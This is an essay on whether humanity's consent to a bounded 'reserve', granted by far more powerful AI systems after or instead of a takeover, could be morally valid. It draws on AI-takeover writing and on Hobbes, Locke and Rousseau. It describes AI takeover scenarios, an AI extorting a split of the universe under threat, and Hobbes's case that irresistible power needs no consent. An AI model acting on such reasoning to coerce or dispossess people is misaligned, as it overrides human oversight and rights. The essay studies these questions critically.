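# Can humanity's consent to a reserve be valid when the other side holds overwhelming power?

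## What is a human reserve, and what is consent supposed to add to it?

A human reserve is a bounded share of territory or resources kept for humanity while more powerful AI systems hold the rest. The share could be the Earth, the solar system, or a small percentage of everything a spacefaring civilisation could ever reach. The idea comes up in writing on the long-run future, mostly among people who expect AI systems to become far more capable than any human institution and ask what would be left for people to live on. Some of these writers imagine humanity agreeing to the arrangement. That raises the old question of whether the agreement of a much weaker party gives the stronger one any right to what it holds. Thomas Hobbes asked it about conquered peoples in the seventeenth century, courts ask it about contracts signed under threat, and it also arises with the treaties by which Indigenous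 nations gave up land and kept reserves of their own.

### Where the reserve comes from, and how big it is

Humanity could end up with a reserve without being asked to agree to it, and without much goodwill from AI systems. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum essay, argues that if AI systems have even a slight regard for human welfare, humanity probably survives on a "tiny sliver" of the matter and energy within reach (about 4 billion galaxies in total, by the essay's figure). A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far beyond human ability, would be limited by matter and not by know-how, so once it had set a share aside, it could make life there very good with almost no further resources. Humans probably wouldn't let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took very little and carried no risk, and the hope is that training on human writing gives AI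 systems a similar attitude. People would still lose room to grow, because the minds inside the reserve could never match the ones outside and their resources would eventually run out.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimates that keeping everyone physically alive would probably delay an AI system's industrial expansion by less than a month, losing it well under one billionth of the resources it could eventually use. Keeping people only as uploads (digital copies of their minds) might take closer to a trillionth. Preserving the Earth's environment would take the most, though still probably less than a billionth. An AI system with a very weak motive to keep people alive might therefore only shelter them on a ruined planet. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that AI systems would have some small motive to keep humans alive, but some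 motives may be too weak to matter, some people may die in the takeover itself, and some AI systems may actively want people dead. Accounting for these, he estimates a 25% chance of extinction and an expected death toll of about half of all living people. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the numbers deserve little weight. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, and doubts that people would sit passively while industry killed them.

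Other writers expect no reserve at all. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky estimates that leaving the Earth its sunlight would take 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of an AI system's income. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77.18 out of his $170 billion, which Arnault would refuse. *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* makes the same point by noting that most people could feed the nearest anthill for almost no money, but don't. Both camps put the share of resources needed below one part in a billion. They disagree about whether AI systems would have any motive to give it up, and one reader who replied to Greenblatt put the chance of that at no more than 10–15%. Octopuses and anthills are weak evidence about the motives of minds that nobody has built yet, so it seems best to suppose that a reserve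 is offered and ask what would follow.

In a second group of scenarios, the reserve comes from a deal or a promise. *Agenda*, which proposes ways to trade with misaligned AI systems (ones whose goals differ from what their developers intended), describes an AI that estimates it has a 99.9% chance of taking over the world. To avoid the remaining risk, it proposes to take 99.9% of the reachable universe and leave humans the other 0.1%. *Sanctuary for Humans* instead starts with humans still in charge. They would commit to reserving the Earth or the solar system for humans forever, before anyone decides what to do with the rest of the universe. This would set aside one star system out of perhaps a septillion (10²⁴).

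The remaining route is a planned handover. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, wants humans to pass most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reason carefully about ethics, after long testing and with strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming. In one compromise version, people keep unfettered control of the solar system "and a big slice of resources", and the AI systems decide what happens everywhere else. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, explain why a split like this might appeal to both sides. They suppose that digital minds could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. If only total welfare counts, giving those minds 99.99% and humans 0.01% is then about 99.99% as good as giving them everything. An ordinary human might find the same split more than 90% as good as humanity keeping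 everything, because total resources would be many orders of magnitude larger than present wealth.

These shares are all small, but they differ greatly in size. Using the figure of 4 billion galaxies, a 0.01% share is 400,000 galaxies. One star system in a septillion is about 10²⁰ times smaller, so someone who would happily agree to the first share might reasonably refuse the second.

### Lasting, good and rightful

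People who discuss a reserve tend to conflate whether it would last, whether it would be good for those who live in it, and whether the stronger party would have a right to maintain it. An arrangement is stable if it tends to last because no party able to upset it has reason to. It is legitimate if its holders have a moral right, and not only the power, to maintain it.

Shulman and Bostrom separate the practical problem of protecting humans indefinitely, once digital minds outnumber and outpace them, from the moral problem of whether measures that looked attractive in advance would be permissible when the time came to carry them out. For the practical problem, they suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement. But they mostly picture objections coming from digital minds, which might ask why humans should hold even 0.01%. They note that a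 simple utilitarian would let humanity perish once it stopped being useful. Human consent raises the opposite question of what entitles the AI systems to the 99.99%.

Whether a reserve benefits the people living in it is also a separate question. One passage in the debate around *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* imagines a weaker species waiting for well-meaning humans to arrive. One member hopes the humans will leave them alone with a trillionth of the universe's resources. Another fears that the humans will have strong opinions about how their society should look, and will remake it in a way about as bad as death. Either outcome could last a billion years on the same share of resources. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how good the long-run future could be, MacAskill (2025) explicitly leaves aside whether a great future must also come about through a just or legitimate process.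 That is a fair way to limit a study of outcomes, but a favourable verdict on the outcome then doesn't settle whether the process was just or legitimate.

Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that democratic participation matters only because of the decisions it leads to, though the subject is contested and his piece doesn't try to argue for the view in full. If the view is correct and extends from voting to consent, then a wise and kind ruler needs nobody's agreement, and legitimacy depends mostly on whether people benefit.

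Only consent seems able to change who has a right to what. It need not make the reserve much more stable. In an overwhelming power asymmetry, one party could impose its terms whatever the other does, and both know it. Humanity can't upset the arrangement anyway, so its agreement makes the reserve more durable only if the AI systems attach some weight to having it. The AI in *Agenda* is willing to give something up for agreement because agreement removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing. Without that chance, the same AI would gain nothing from the exchange. Agreement might also bring some benefit, since people who have a say can ask for terms that suit them, but a well-informed AI system could grant those terms unasked.

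### What consent does

Consent is valid when it changes rights and duties, by giving a permission, transferring a right or creating an obligation. Suppose a woman owns a garden. She can let her neighbour walk across it, so that he isn't trespassing when he does. She can sell him the far end, after which she needs his permission to enter it. She can promise him never to build near the fence, which gives her a new duty. She can also authorise her brother to settle the boundary for her, so that his signature binds her as her own would.

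Each of these conditions can fail even though she said yes. If she was delirious with fever, she lacked the competence to decide. If the neighbour hid the fact that the only well is at the far end, she lacked information that mattered. If he threatened to burn the house down unless she sold, she didn't act voluntarily. This is duress, which is pressure on a choice, usually from a threat, that can invalidate consent. And if her brother signed without asking her, he had no authority to speak for her, even if the price was good. Philosophers usually list the conditions as competence, information, voluntariness and authority, though they disagree about how to define them, especially voluntariness.

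Whether an act wrongs someone can depend on whether they consented to it. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt counts among the dead people whom AI systems upload without their consent, unless they would be fine with it on reflection. He doesn't count people who agreed, even though the scanning and the resulting digital mind could be identical.

Agreeing to a reserve would involve several of these changes, and some could be valid even if others were not. Humanity might promise to stay within its share and not resist, authorise AI systems to govern the people inside, permit the use of places where people already live or work, or transfer its claim to everything else. The authorisation matters because, according to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, any surviving humanity lives under superintelligent governance one way or another. The transfer seems weakest, because nobody can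 sell what they don't own, and it is far from clear that humanity owns galaxies it has never visited. One commenter on *Sanctuary for Humans* wondered how anybody's "share of the universe" could have been decided in advance. If humanity has no title to distant space, its consent can't give AI systems title to it, though a promise not to interfere could still bind.

Acceptance is weaker than consent. Everyone on a reserve might accept it, in the sense that nobody protests and most people say they are content, and it could still lack legitimacy. They may have given up because protest is pointless, never heard what their ancestors lost or how, or grown up with the arrangement and never faced a choice about it. Such contentment is good evidence of stability and some evidence of benefit, but it doesn't show that anyone gave the AI systems a right.

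### Three cases

How far humanity's agreement can meet the conditions depends on when and how the offer comes, and three cases cover most of the variety.

In the threat case, the AI systems say that humanity will be destroyed or dispossessed unless it accepts the reserve. The 99.9% bargain in *Agenda* is an example, or very close to one. The AI's tone is polite, but its proposal only makes sense because of what it will do if humans refuse. The whole argument for humans to accept is that they would be better off than if they refused. The garden owner could give the same reason for selling to the neighbour with the matches. The Redwood Research notes exclude from their definition of takeover any power that AI systems get through trade with humans, as long as the systems largely keep their side of the deal, and they don't treat trades under threat separately. By that definition the bargain wouldn't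 count as a takeover. Whether it should count depends on how the threat affects the validity of humanity's consent.

In the silent-power case, the AI systems make no threat, but they could take everything whatever humanity's answer. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* supplies the background, and this case adds that the AI systems ask first, out of their slight regard for people. Humanity says yes. Nobody has lied, and the terms may be generous, but a refusal would have changed nothing unless the AI systems chose to respect it. The essay's reply to the charge of coercion is that humans already obey the laws of physics in every detail, and physics doesn't coerce their will. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the AI systems, unlike physics, can choose between alternatives.

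In the early case, humanity agrees to the reserve while it can still refuse and bargain. The handover that Bentham's Bulldog favours would fit, provided that people really could call it off. *Agenda* also describes a weaker AI, with only a 20% chance of taking over, that proposes an 80/20 split. That example is messier because it still involves a threat, and because humanity keeps the 80%, which makes the AI's share the bounded one. *Sanctuary for Humans* argues for promising the sanctuary first, because people can't think straight about the rest of the universe while their own survival is at stake, as if with a gun to their heads. On that view, a secure reserve comes before free consent and helps make it possible, whereas in the threat case humanity has to consent in order to get the reserve.

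The early case looks the most promising for consent, but it may not be available for long. Bentham's Bulldog thinks humans will probably stop making most important decisions in the long run, whatever they choose now, because AI systems will be so much more capable. An agreement that humanity could have refused when it signed would then have to hold after the balance of power had changed completely.

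## Does a promise made in fear of death bind the person who makes it?

Most people would say that a promise made at knifepoint is not binding. If they are right, humanity's agreement in the threat case gives the AI systems nothing. The best-known argument against this view comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. He published *Leviathan* in 1651, after a decade in which England had fought a civil war, executed its king and become a republic. Many people thought the republic lacked legitimacy because its authority rested on Oliver Cromwell's army. His readers therefore faced a practical question about whether people who give in to an army owe it anything afterwards.

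### Hobbes's argument

Hobbes defines liberty narrowly in *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, as the absence of external impediments to motion. A man in chains lacks liberty, but a sailor who throws his goods overboard for fear the ship will sink acts freely, since he could keep them if he wanted to. So does someone who pays a debt only to stay out of prison. On this account, fear is one more reason for acting, so people who sign away a territory to save their lives also sign freely.

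The sailor who throws his goods overboard in a storm shows that frightened people can act voluntarily. But a storm can't acquire a claim to his goods. When an enemy both causes the fear and receives the promise, we also have to ask what the enemy has gained, and we can't answer that from the sailor's case.

In *Leviathan*, chapters 13 to 15, Hobbes argues that fear doesn't invalidate a covenant, a contract in which one party trusts the other to perform later. He imagines people living without any government, in what he calls the condition of mere nature. Everyone there may do whatever he judges necessary to preserve himself, even to other people's bodies, and nothing counts as unjust. A captive who promises his enemy a ransom has made an ordinary trade of money for his life, and no law forbids him to pay. Hobbes reasons that whatever a man may lawfully do anyway, he may lawfully promise to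 do out of fear, and what he lawfully promises he can't lawfully break. He applies this even to a thief on the road, so if I promise the thief money to let me go, I owe it until the civil law releases me.

Civil law releases people from promises made in fear of death. In chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, Hobbes accepts this but denies that fear is the reason. He argues that a promise to do something illegal is void because the person had no right to do it, and that a promise to do something legal lapses only because the sovereign (the person or assembly with supreme power in a state) rules that it does. If AI systems could overpower every human government, no court would stand above both them and humanity, so on this view nobody could release humanity from its promise.

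Chapter 20 also holds the most famous part of the case, which is an argument from absurdity. Hobbes distinguishes sovereignty by institution, where people choose a ruler, from sovereignty by acquisition, where they submit to a conqueror out of fear of him. The argument goes like this:

1. People create both kinds of government by covenant, and they do it out of fear. They fear one another when they choose a ruler, and they fear the ruler himself when he has conquered them.
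2. Suppose that fear of death or violence makes a covenant void.
3. Then the covenant behind every government is void, and no subject anywhere has a duty to obey.
4. This is absurd, so fear doesn't make a covenant void.

A critic who holds that fear voids promises can limit the claim to promises obtained by threats. A shopkeeper who hires a guard because she is afraid of burglars owes the guard his wages. If she promises a burglar a monthly payment because he has threatened to burn the shop down, she plausibly owes him nothing. She is afraid in both cases, but only the burglar got her promise by threatening her. If only that kind of fear voids a covenant, then governments that people chose out of fear of one another are still valid, and only those imposed by conquest are in doubt.

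Hobbes offers a second defence in *A Review, and Conclusion*, the closing part of *Leviathan*. He writes that there is hardly a state in the world "whose beginnings can in conscience be justified", so if conquest can't create authority, almost no government has any. This argument seems stronger to me than the one in chapter 20 because it relies on the history of states and doesn't treat all fears alike. But it persuades only people who find that conclusion unacceptable, and some of Hobbes's critics were happy to accept much of it.

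Scholars also disagree about how far Hobbes meant to equate regimes founded by institution with those founded by conquest. According to the European Hobbes Society's *On J. Matthew Hoye*, a reply in a debate about Hoye's book on *Leviathan*, chapter 12 of Hobbes's text supports a fundamental distinction between the two. In chapter 20, however, Hobbes states outright that the sovereign's rights are the same in both.

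Scholars also dispute what Hobbes means by saying that a covenant binds. Eggers (2009), in *Liberty and contractual obligation in Hobbes*, examines the view of Brian Barry, D. D. Raphael and Bernd Ludwig that keeping a contract is a different kind of duty from obeying the laws of nature, which are rules of prudence. If they are wrong, and people should keep covenants only because breaking them is unwise, then a promise made in fear adds little to the fear that produced it. Humanity would be prudent to stay inside the reserve, but that was already true before it promised.

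Even if the whole argument succeeds, humanity's promise about distant galaxies would, on this view too, at most give humans a duty not to interfere. In the condition of mere nature, a conqueror already has a right to everything, in the weak sense that nothing he takes is unjust. Hobbes explains in chapter 14 that someone who gives up a right doesn't give anybody else a new one, but only stops standing in the way.

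### Servants and slaves

Hobbes says in chapter 20 that a victor's right to rule comes from the covenant of the defeated person, who promises obedience in return for his life and the freedom of his body, rather than from the victory itself. Until the defeated person promises, he is an enemy. A soldier who cries for quarter hasn't secured even his life, because the victor has only put off deciding what to do with him.

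For Hobbes, a captive who has made the covenant and whom the master trusts to walk about freely is a servant, and he has to obey. A captive in chains or in prison is a slave, who owes his master nothing and may break out and kill him without injustice. Luban (2018), in *Hobbesian Slavery*, finds this doctrine in all of Hobbes's major political works and traces it to an unusual idea of rights. A natural right in Hobbes imposes no duties on anyone else, so the slave may resist, the master may try to keep him down, and neither wrongs the other. The slave's right to resist therefore doesn't imply, as we would normally think, that the master had no right to hold him, and Luban is clear that the doctrine doesn't condemn slavery.

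Hobbes's distinction between the servant and the slave depends on chains, even though both were equally afraid and equally defeated. Baumgold (2013), in *“Trust” in Hobbes’s Political Thought*, offers an explanation. Roman lawyers had justified slavery as an exchange, in which a general sold his prisoners and so preserved their lives. Hobbes kept the idea of an exchange but thought the master had to do more than spare the captive's life. He also had to trust the captive, by relying on his promise instead of chains. Baumgold raises the worry that the victor then seems to decide whether the relationship is consensual. She answers that both sides have a part to perform, since the master must protect and the captive must obey, and each trusts the other to do so.

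The trust requirement creates a problem for a human reserve. In a passage that Baumgold quotes from the earlier work *De Cive*, Hobbes says that not every spared captive has made a contract, because not every captive has enough freedom to run away, stop serving or do his lord some mischief if he wanted to. Under an overwhelming power asymmetry, humans could do none of these things effectively. The AI systems wouldn't need to trust anyone, because betrayal could not harm them. On a strict reading, the people in the reserve would then never have become servants. They would owe the AI systems no obedience and could resist given the chance, but the AI systems would not wrong them by holding them there.

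The strict reading may be too strict. By the time of *Leviathan* the test is mostly about chains and prisons, and Hobbes allows that a man held by the enemy's guards can bind himself if the enemy leaves him his bodily liberty. A reserve as large as the solar system isn't much like a cell. But Hobbes also writes in the same chapter that anything confined to a space by an external body, such as water held in by banks, lacks the liberty to go further. A lot might therefore depend on how the AI systems kept people inside. Humans who stayed because they had promised to would look like servants, while those held by a barrier that nobody could cross would look like captives, even if they had signed an agreement.

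### Consent by living there

In 1650 the English republic required adult men to promise to be faithful to it as a government without a king or a House of Lords. Many who had sworn loyalty to the king wondered whether they could honestly make this promise, known as the Engagement. Historians call the pamphlet debate about it the Engagement controversy. Several writers, now called de facto theorists, argued that people owe obedience to whichever power actually protects them, however it came to rule.

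In his closing chapter, Hobbes says that a subject becomes obliged to a conqueror when he is free to submit and does so, by words or some other sufficient sign. An ordinary subject is free to submit once his means of life lie within the enemy's garrisons. A soldier must wait until his own side can no longer keep an army in the field and feed him. Hobbes adds that submission harms the enemy more than refusal does, because people who submit give him only part of their property, while those who refuse lose all of it to him.

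Living openly under the conqueror's protection is a sufficient sign of submission, even for someone the conqueror never asked for a promise, perhaps because he was too unimportant. If he lives there secretly, the conqueror may treat him as a spy. By this standard, nearly everyone in a reserve would be a consenting subject from the day the AI systems took charge.

Kinch Hoekstra concludes that Hobbes was always "a consent theorist and a de facto theorist of authority". In Hoekstra's reading, Hobbes connects the two positions through tacit consent and through consent he attributes to people in situations where they would need to give it. Hobbes is a consent theorist throughout if this counts as consent, and otherwise a particular kind of de facto theorist. Baumgold, who quotes Hoekstra, broadly agrees but thinks that tacit consent is a minor part of the theory and that trust connects the two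 positions.

Other scholars resist placing Hobbes among the defenders of whoever holds power. Brito Vieira points out that he had linked protection with obedience well before 1651, and thinks he used the de facto theorists' favourite formula mostly for show. Malcolm (2016), in *Thomas Hobbes*, rejects the old charge that Hobbes taught that might is right, and says that modern liberals built on parts of his theory, including the crucial role it gives to consent.

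Attributed consent, however, can't do what people usually want consent to do. In the silent-power case, some people say yes to the reserve, some say no but go on living there, and nobody asks the rest. All of them count as having consented, whatever they said, because only the AI systems' protection keeps them alive. Some of them have at most accepted the reserve, and others haven't even done that.

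Hobbes usefully warns conquerors to demand only future obedience, not approval of their past actions, because rulers who rest their power on the justice of an old war give every later rebel an argument. AI systems that followed this advice could ask people to respect a boundary without asking them to say that the takeover was right. That request would be more honest and probably easier to honor.

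### No guaranteed share

If humanity became a subject in Hobbes's sense, with the trust and freedom he requires, its share of the universe would still belong to its master. According to chapter 20, the master owns everything the servant has, including his goods, labour, servants and children, and may use them as often as he sees fit. The servant has authorised whatever the master does, so if the master kills him for disobeying, the servant is the author of the killing and can't complain of injury. Hobbes gives a sovereign the same rights over a conquered nation as over a nation that chose him.

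Hobbes accepts that when King David had the innocent Uriah killed, he broke the law of nature and wronged God but didn't wrong Uriah, because Uriah had given him the right to do as he pleased. In Hobbes's view, a subject may sue the sovereign over land if the sovereign claims it under an existing law and allows the suit, but has no case if the sovereign takes the land simply by his power. Hobbes even holds that when a sovereign grants subjects a liberty that would stop him from providing for their safety, the grant is void unless he gives up sovereignty altogether.

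A reserve on these terms is an allowance that the AI systems can withdraw. They might promise the solar system to humanity forever, and later conclude that they needed control of it to keep everyone safe. Humans would have no grounds for complaint, since they had authorised the decision in advance. This conflicts with most people's likely reason for agreeing, which is to get something they can count on.

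Under Hobbes's account, humans would keep a few liberties. Nobody can be obliged to kill himself, to give up food, air or medicine, or to stop resisting people who attack him. The duty to obey also lasts only as long as the sovereign can protect his subjects. These exceptions matter if the AI systems fail or turn violent, but they only permit humans to disobey and don't oblige the AI systems to leave humanity any land.

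### The weaker prince

Chapter 14 of Leviathan contains another model that fits a reserve much better. Hobbes says that if a weaker prince makes a disadvantageous peace with a stronger one out of fear, he has to keep it, unless some new and just cause of fear arises to renew the war. The weaker prince may give up a province, but he goes on ruling the rest. He doesn't become a servant, and the stronger prince has no claim to everything he has. In the same way, humanity might promise not to contest the rest of the universe while remaining a separate party with its own territory.

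On paper, the exception for new fears seems to favour humanity, because it binds the stronger party more tightly. Hobbes insists that the cause of fear must come after the agreement, because something that didn't stop a man from promising can't excuse him from keeping his promise. Humans couldn't cite the AI systems' enormous power, since they knew about it when they agreed, but they could cite a fleet massing at the boundary or the seizure of a moon. The AI systems would find it much harder to claim a just fear of humans, who can't hurt them.

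In practice the stronger party has less reason to keep its word, and the reason Hobbes offers depends on a rough equality that would be missing. He begins with the claim that the weakest man can kill the strongest, by plotting or by joining with others. In chapter 15 he answers a character he calls the Fool, who asks why anyone should keep a covenant when breaking it would leave him strong enough to ignore everybody else. Hobbes replies that nobody can survive a state of war without allies, and that allies will shut out a man who openly breaks his word whenever it suits him, unless they make a mistake, which he can't count on. That gives an ambitious nobleman good reason to keep his promises, but not an AI system that needs no human allies. The argument would regain some force if there were many AI systems that depended on one another and cared whether their partners kept promises to humans,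 but those are large assumptions.

Timing is also a problem. Hobbes says that without a common power to enforce agreements, whoever performs first betrays himself to his enemy, and that any reasonable suspicion voids a covenant that neither side has yet performed. He makes an exception where one side has already performed, so the ransom counts as a debt because the captor has already let the prisoner live. In a peace over a reserve, the AI systems would have to keep performing their side for millions of years by leaving the reserve alone, while humanity would perform its most important part at the start, by giving up whatever power it still has to resist.

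It is also doubtful whether humanity could count as a prince at all. In chapter 20, Hobbes says a family is not properly a commonwealth (a state) unless it is strong enough that an enemy can't subdue it without risking a war. When people are plainly too weak to defend themselves even together, each may run or surrender as he thinks best, like a small company of soldiers surprised by an army. Humanity is in the same position when the other side holds overwhelming power. It could fit the model of the weaker prince in the early case, while it can still put up a fight. Once the asymmetry is complete, Hobbes's theory seems to leave only submission on the master's terms or captivity.

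### Locke on robbers and conquerors

John Locke, writing a generation after Hobbes, thought that an unjust conqueror gains no more right from forced consent than a robber does. In the *Second Treatise of Government*, he imagines a robber who breaks into his house and, holding a dagger to his throat, makes him seal a deed transferring his estate. The deed gives the robber no title, and if the offender wears a crown, that only makes the crime worse. The robber's victim can go to law, and if he can't, his son may. The conquered have no court on earth, so they and their descendants may "appeal to heaven", by which Locke means that they may fight to recover their rights.

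He then turns to the objection that the conquered agreed to be ruled. People who say this, he notes, concede that the conqueror needs consent, so the only question left is whether promises extorted by wrongful force count. He answers that they "bind not at all". If someone takes my horse by force, the horse is still mine and he must give it back. Likewise, if he takes a promise by force, he must release me from it, and if he doesn't, I may release myself. The law of nature creates obligations through its own rules, so breaking those rules can't oblige me. It makes no difference that I spoke the words myself, just as it makes none that I handed the thief my purse.

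The argument depends on the word "wrongful", and Locke allows that some conquerors are in the right, though he limits their power too. A just conqueror has absolute power over the lives of those who fought unjustly against him, but none over people who took no part, because the people never gave their rulers the power to wage an unjust war. He may take property only to cover his losses. Locke reckons that a war seldom destroys more than a year or two of a country's produce, and that even five years' produce is worth far less than land a people would otherwise hold forever. If reparations would leave the children of the defeated to starve, a conqueror with enough to spare must take less.

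If a few governments launched an unprovoked attack on AI systems that had harmed nobody, and lost, Locke's principles would allow the AI systems to punish those responsible and recover the damage. The AI systems would gain no right to confine everyone else to a reserve, and certainly none to confine people born later. Locke holds that descendants of a conquered people may throw off the conqueror's government until they are free to choose their rulers, or at least live under standing laws they have consented to, with secure property.

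Unlike Hobbes, Locke also holds the stronger side to its promises to the weaker. If a conqueror grants a man and his heirs a thousand acres forever, still being the stronger doesn't entitle him to take them back later. Otherwise, every promise by a powerful person would be a mockery. Locke says that even God is bound by his promises. So in the threat case, the AI systems would have to honour their grant of the reserve, while humans would have no duty to honour the surrender they made to get it. The duties differ, even if that may look unfair to the AI systems, because they made their promise freely and humanity didn't.

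Locke's theory supports humanity's claim to the Earth, and to whatever else people already live on or use, much better than its claim to the rest of the universe. Locke thinks that where a people has more land than it possesses and uses, anyone may make use of the waste. Nobody is using distant galaxies, so on this principle the AI systems could settle them without asking. Humanity's promise to stay away would be void because it was extorted, but the AI systems wouldn't need it.

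### Rousseau on selling people their own lives

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau attacks the conqueror's claim first as a claim from force and then as a claim from agreement. He says that force is a physical power and that he can't see what moral effect it could have. Giving way to it is necessary, or at best prudent. If force did create right, the right would pass to anyone who became stronger, and people could rightfully disobey as soon as they could get away with it. A right that disappears whenever force fails adds nothing to the force. If a brigand surprises him at the edge of a wood, he has to hand over his purse, but he would have no duty to give it up if he could keep it back.

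Hobbes can agree with nearly all of this, because he also thinks that victory alone gives no right. The second objection challenges him more directly. Earlier writers, above all the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, had argued that a victor may kill the people he defeats, so they may give up their liberty in exchange for their lives, and both sides gain. Rousseau answers that the victor has no right to kill them. War is a relation between states, and individuals are enemies only as soldiers. Once they lay down their arms, they are simply human beings again, and nobody may kill them. The victor is therefore demanding their liberty in exchange for lives he had no right to take.

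Even if victors could rightfully kill, Rousseau continues, the bargain wouldn't end the war. A victor who spares a man in order to use him does him no favour, because he is still treating him as an enemy, only more profitably. The man need obey only as far as the victor can force him. An agreement that gives one side absolute authority and demands unlimited obedience from the other is empty, because a master who may demand everything can't owe anything in return. Rousseau mocks it as an agreement wholly at the other side's expense and wholly for the master's benefit, which both will keep for as long as the master likes. Parents also couldn't give away their children's freedom along with their own, so every generation would have to be able to accept or reject the arrangement.

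The objection about emptiness is very strong against Hobbes's master and servant, because the master owns everything the servant has. It is weaker against the weaker prince's peace, because each side keeps something and owes something. A reserve would meet this objection if its borders were fixed and the AI systems had a real duty to respect them, but not if they could redraw the borders whenever they liked. Fixed borders still wouldn't answer the objection about selling people their own lives, because in the threat case humanity would be accepting the reserve in exchange for the AI systems not killing people they had no right to kill.

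### Could anyone trust a surrender?

A defender of Hobbes can reply that Locke and Rousseau's view endangers the people it is meant to protect. If a promise made in fear of death never binds, a victor has no reason to accept one. He will kill his prisoners or keep them in chains, and they will wish they could have bound themselves. By this reasoning, if humanity's surrender were not binding, humanity might receive no reserve.

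The less a victor has to fear from a broken promise, the less he needs a surrender to be binding. Suppose that he gains 10 from a captive who keeps his word and loses 90 to one who breaks it. Sparing the captive is worthwhile only if the captive is more than 90% likely to keep his word, and a belief that he owes obedience might well make him that likely to do so. Now suppose that the victor loses nothing if the captive breaks his word. He then gains by sparing the captive even if the captive will probably betray him. A victor with overwhelming power is in this second position. AI systems with that much power might accept a surrender out of kindness, but whether it bound anybody wouldn't affect their safety.

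It can be useful to be able to make a binding promise, but that doesn't show that a promise made under threat binds. Chwang, in *On Coerced Promises*, observes that relying on a coerced promise is less rational than relying on a free promise or a coerced action. He says this is partly because a coerced promise has no moral force, so nobody can cite the general duty to keep promises as a reason to trust it. The comparison with actions suggests how surrender works without any such duty. A victor who makes his enemies hand over their weapons doesn't have to rely on their promise not to use them.

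Treating surrenders as binding would also make threats more rewarding. If a robber could collect next month on a promise made tonight, robbery would pay better. The rule that helps a captive once he is seized also gives other people a reason to seize captives. It is hard to say in general which effect is larger. Ransoms between armies probably saved many lives, but those armies were already at war, whereas the AI systems would be deciding whether to make a threat in the first place. Some philosophers take a position in between. Saprai's *Promising Under Duress* reports Seana Shiffrin's view that the coercer never gains a right to have the promise kept, but that a promise the victim initiates may still change what the victim ought to do.

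### Luban's defence, and the point still in dispute

Luban (2024), in *Prisoner, Sailor, Soldier, Spy*, argues that Hobbes's account of coercion survives the most common objections and is politically better than the common-sense alternatives we inherited from Hobbes's critics. He traces much of the account to Aristotle, and thinks Hobbes reworked it considerably between his early writings and *Leviathan* to deal with the aftermath of the civil war. In an interview with Alexander Collin, Luban explains that Aristotle thought an action had to be voluntary to deserve praise or blame, but didn't consider this the most important thing about it. Liberals later put much more weight on free choice, which made it disturbing to say that a man who gives his wallet to a highway robber makes a kind of voluntary contract.

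Luban connects Hobbes with Robert Hale, an American legal scholar who saw coercion everywhere in economic life. On what Luban calls the "Hobbes-Hale position", people can never make their relationships entirely free of coercion. The best a society can do is distribute coercion so that it serves the common good, and compare systems by how much practical power they give people to pursue their own aims. Applied to a reserve, this means focusing less on whether humanity consented freely and more on what people could do there.

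A valid agreement doesn't require both parties to be free of pressure, but that doesn't seem to me to justify the conqueror's claim. If handing a robber your wallet counts as voluntary, then calling an act voluntary settles very little, and the robber still needs some other reason why he is entitled to the wallet, or to the money you promised him for tomorrow. Even if every agreement involves some pressure, it doesn't follow that all pressure gives the same rights to the people who apply it. Modern theories of duress try to say exactly what separates a robber's threat from a hard bargain.

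Locke and Rousseau disagree with Hobbes about what the strong owe the weak before any agreement. Locke and Rousseau think that the robber and the victor already have a duty not to kill, so when they offer to spare people in return for obedience, they are offering only what they already owe. Hobbes thinks that no such duty exists between them without a common power, so the bargain is fair. Few people now would accept that killing a defenceless person wrongs nobody unless a government forbids it. Hobbes isn't entirely comfortable with it either, since he says that David sinned in killing Uriah, though he denies that the wrong was done to Uriah. AI systems that could understand the offer they were making could presumably also understand a duty not to kill, and if they have that duty, Locke and Rousseau are right about the threat case.

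Hobbes's more modest claim, that fear alone doesn't make a promise void, still holds. People might agree to a reserve because they feared one another, or feared a war between rival states that each controlled powerful AI systems. If the other party hadn't caused that fear and wasn't threatening to make things worse, the people's promise could bind them, just as the frightened shopkeeper's promise to pay the guard binds her.

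## Would a power that no one can resist need anyone's consent?

Locke and Rousseau hold that a promise extorted by force gives the conqueror no rights. AI systems could answer that they never needed the promise, drawing on Hobbes's account of God's right to rule, late in *Leviathan*. If his argument also works for AI systems, they could take everything without wronging anyone, so it would make no difference whether humanity's consent to a reserve is valid.

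### Why Hobbes's people make agreements

Hobbes argues in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* that people are roughly equal because the weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting or by finding allies. In *De Cive* (1642), he defines equals as those who can do equal things to each other. Killing is the most that anyone can do, so people who can kill each other are equals, however much they differ in strength or intelligence.

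For Hobbes, equality gives people a reason to make agreements. In the condition of mere nature, the right to preserve oneself amounts to a right to everything, but this right is almost useless because everyone else has it too and is strong enough to insist on it. Winning a fight doesn't help for long, because a conqueror still faces so many dangers that Hobbes thinks it would be a miracle if even the strongest man died of old age. So each person does better to give up the right to everything, provided that others do the same.

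This reasoning depends on the danger people pose to one another. A party that nobody could endanger would have no reason to join in.

### Power without a covenant

In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes explains why God may rule people and make them suffer even when they have done nothing wrong. He bases God's right on irresistible power, not on any gratitude people owe God for creating them. In his account, everyone by nature had a right to rule everyone else, but nobody could enforce it, so people gave it up for their own safety and agreed on a sovereign. A man with irresistible power would have had no reason to give it up, and could have ruled and defended everybody as he saw fit. Hobbes concludes that dominion over all people naturally belongs to anyone whose power is irresistible. He finds the same view in the Book of Job. When Job protests his innocence, God doesn't accuse him of sin,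 but asks where he was when God laid the foundations of the earth.

In this argument, everyone has the right at the start, and power only removes the reason for giving it up. Since the right doesn't come from power, Rousseau's objection that force can't produce a right doesn't quite apply.

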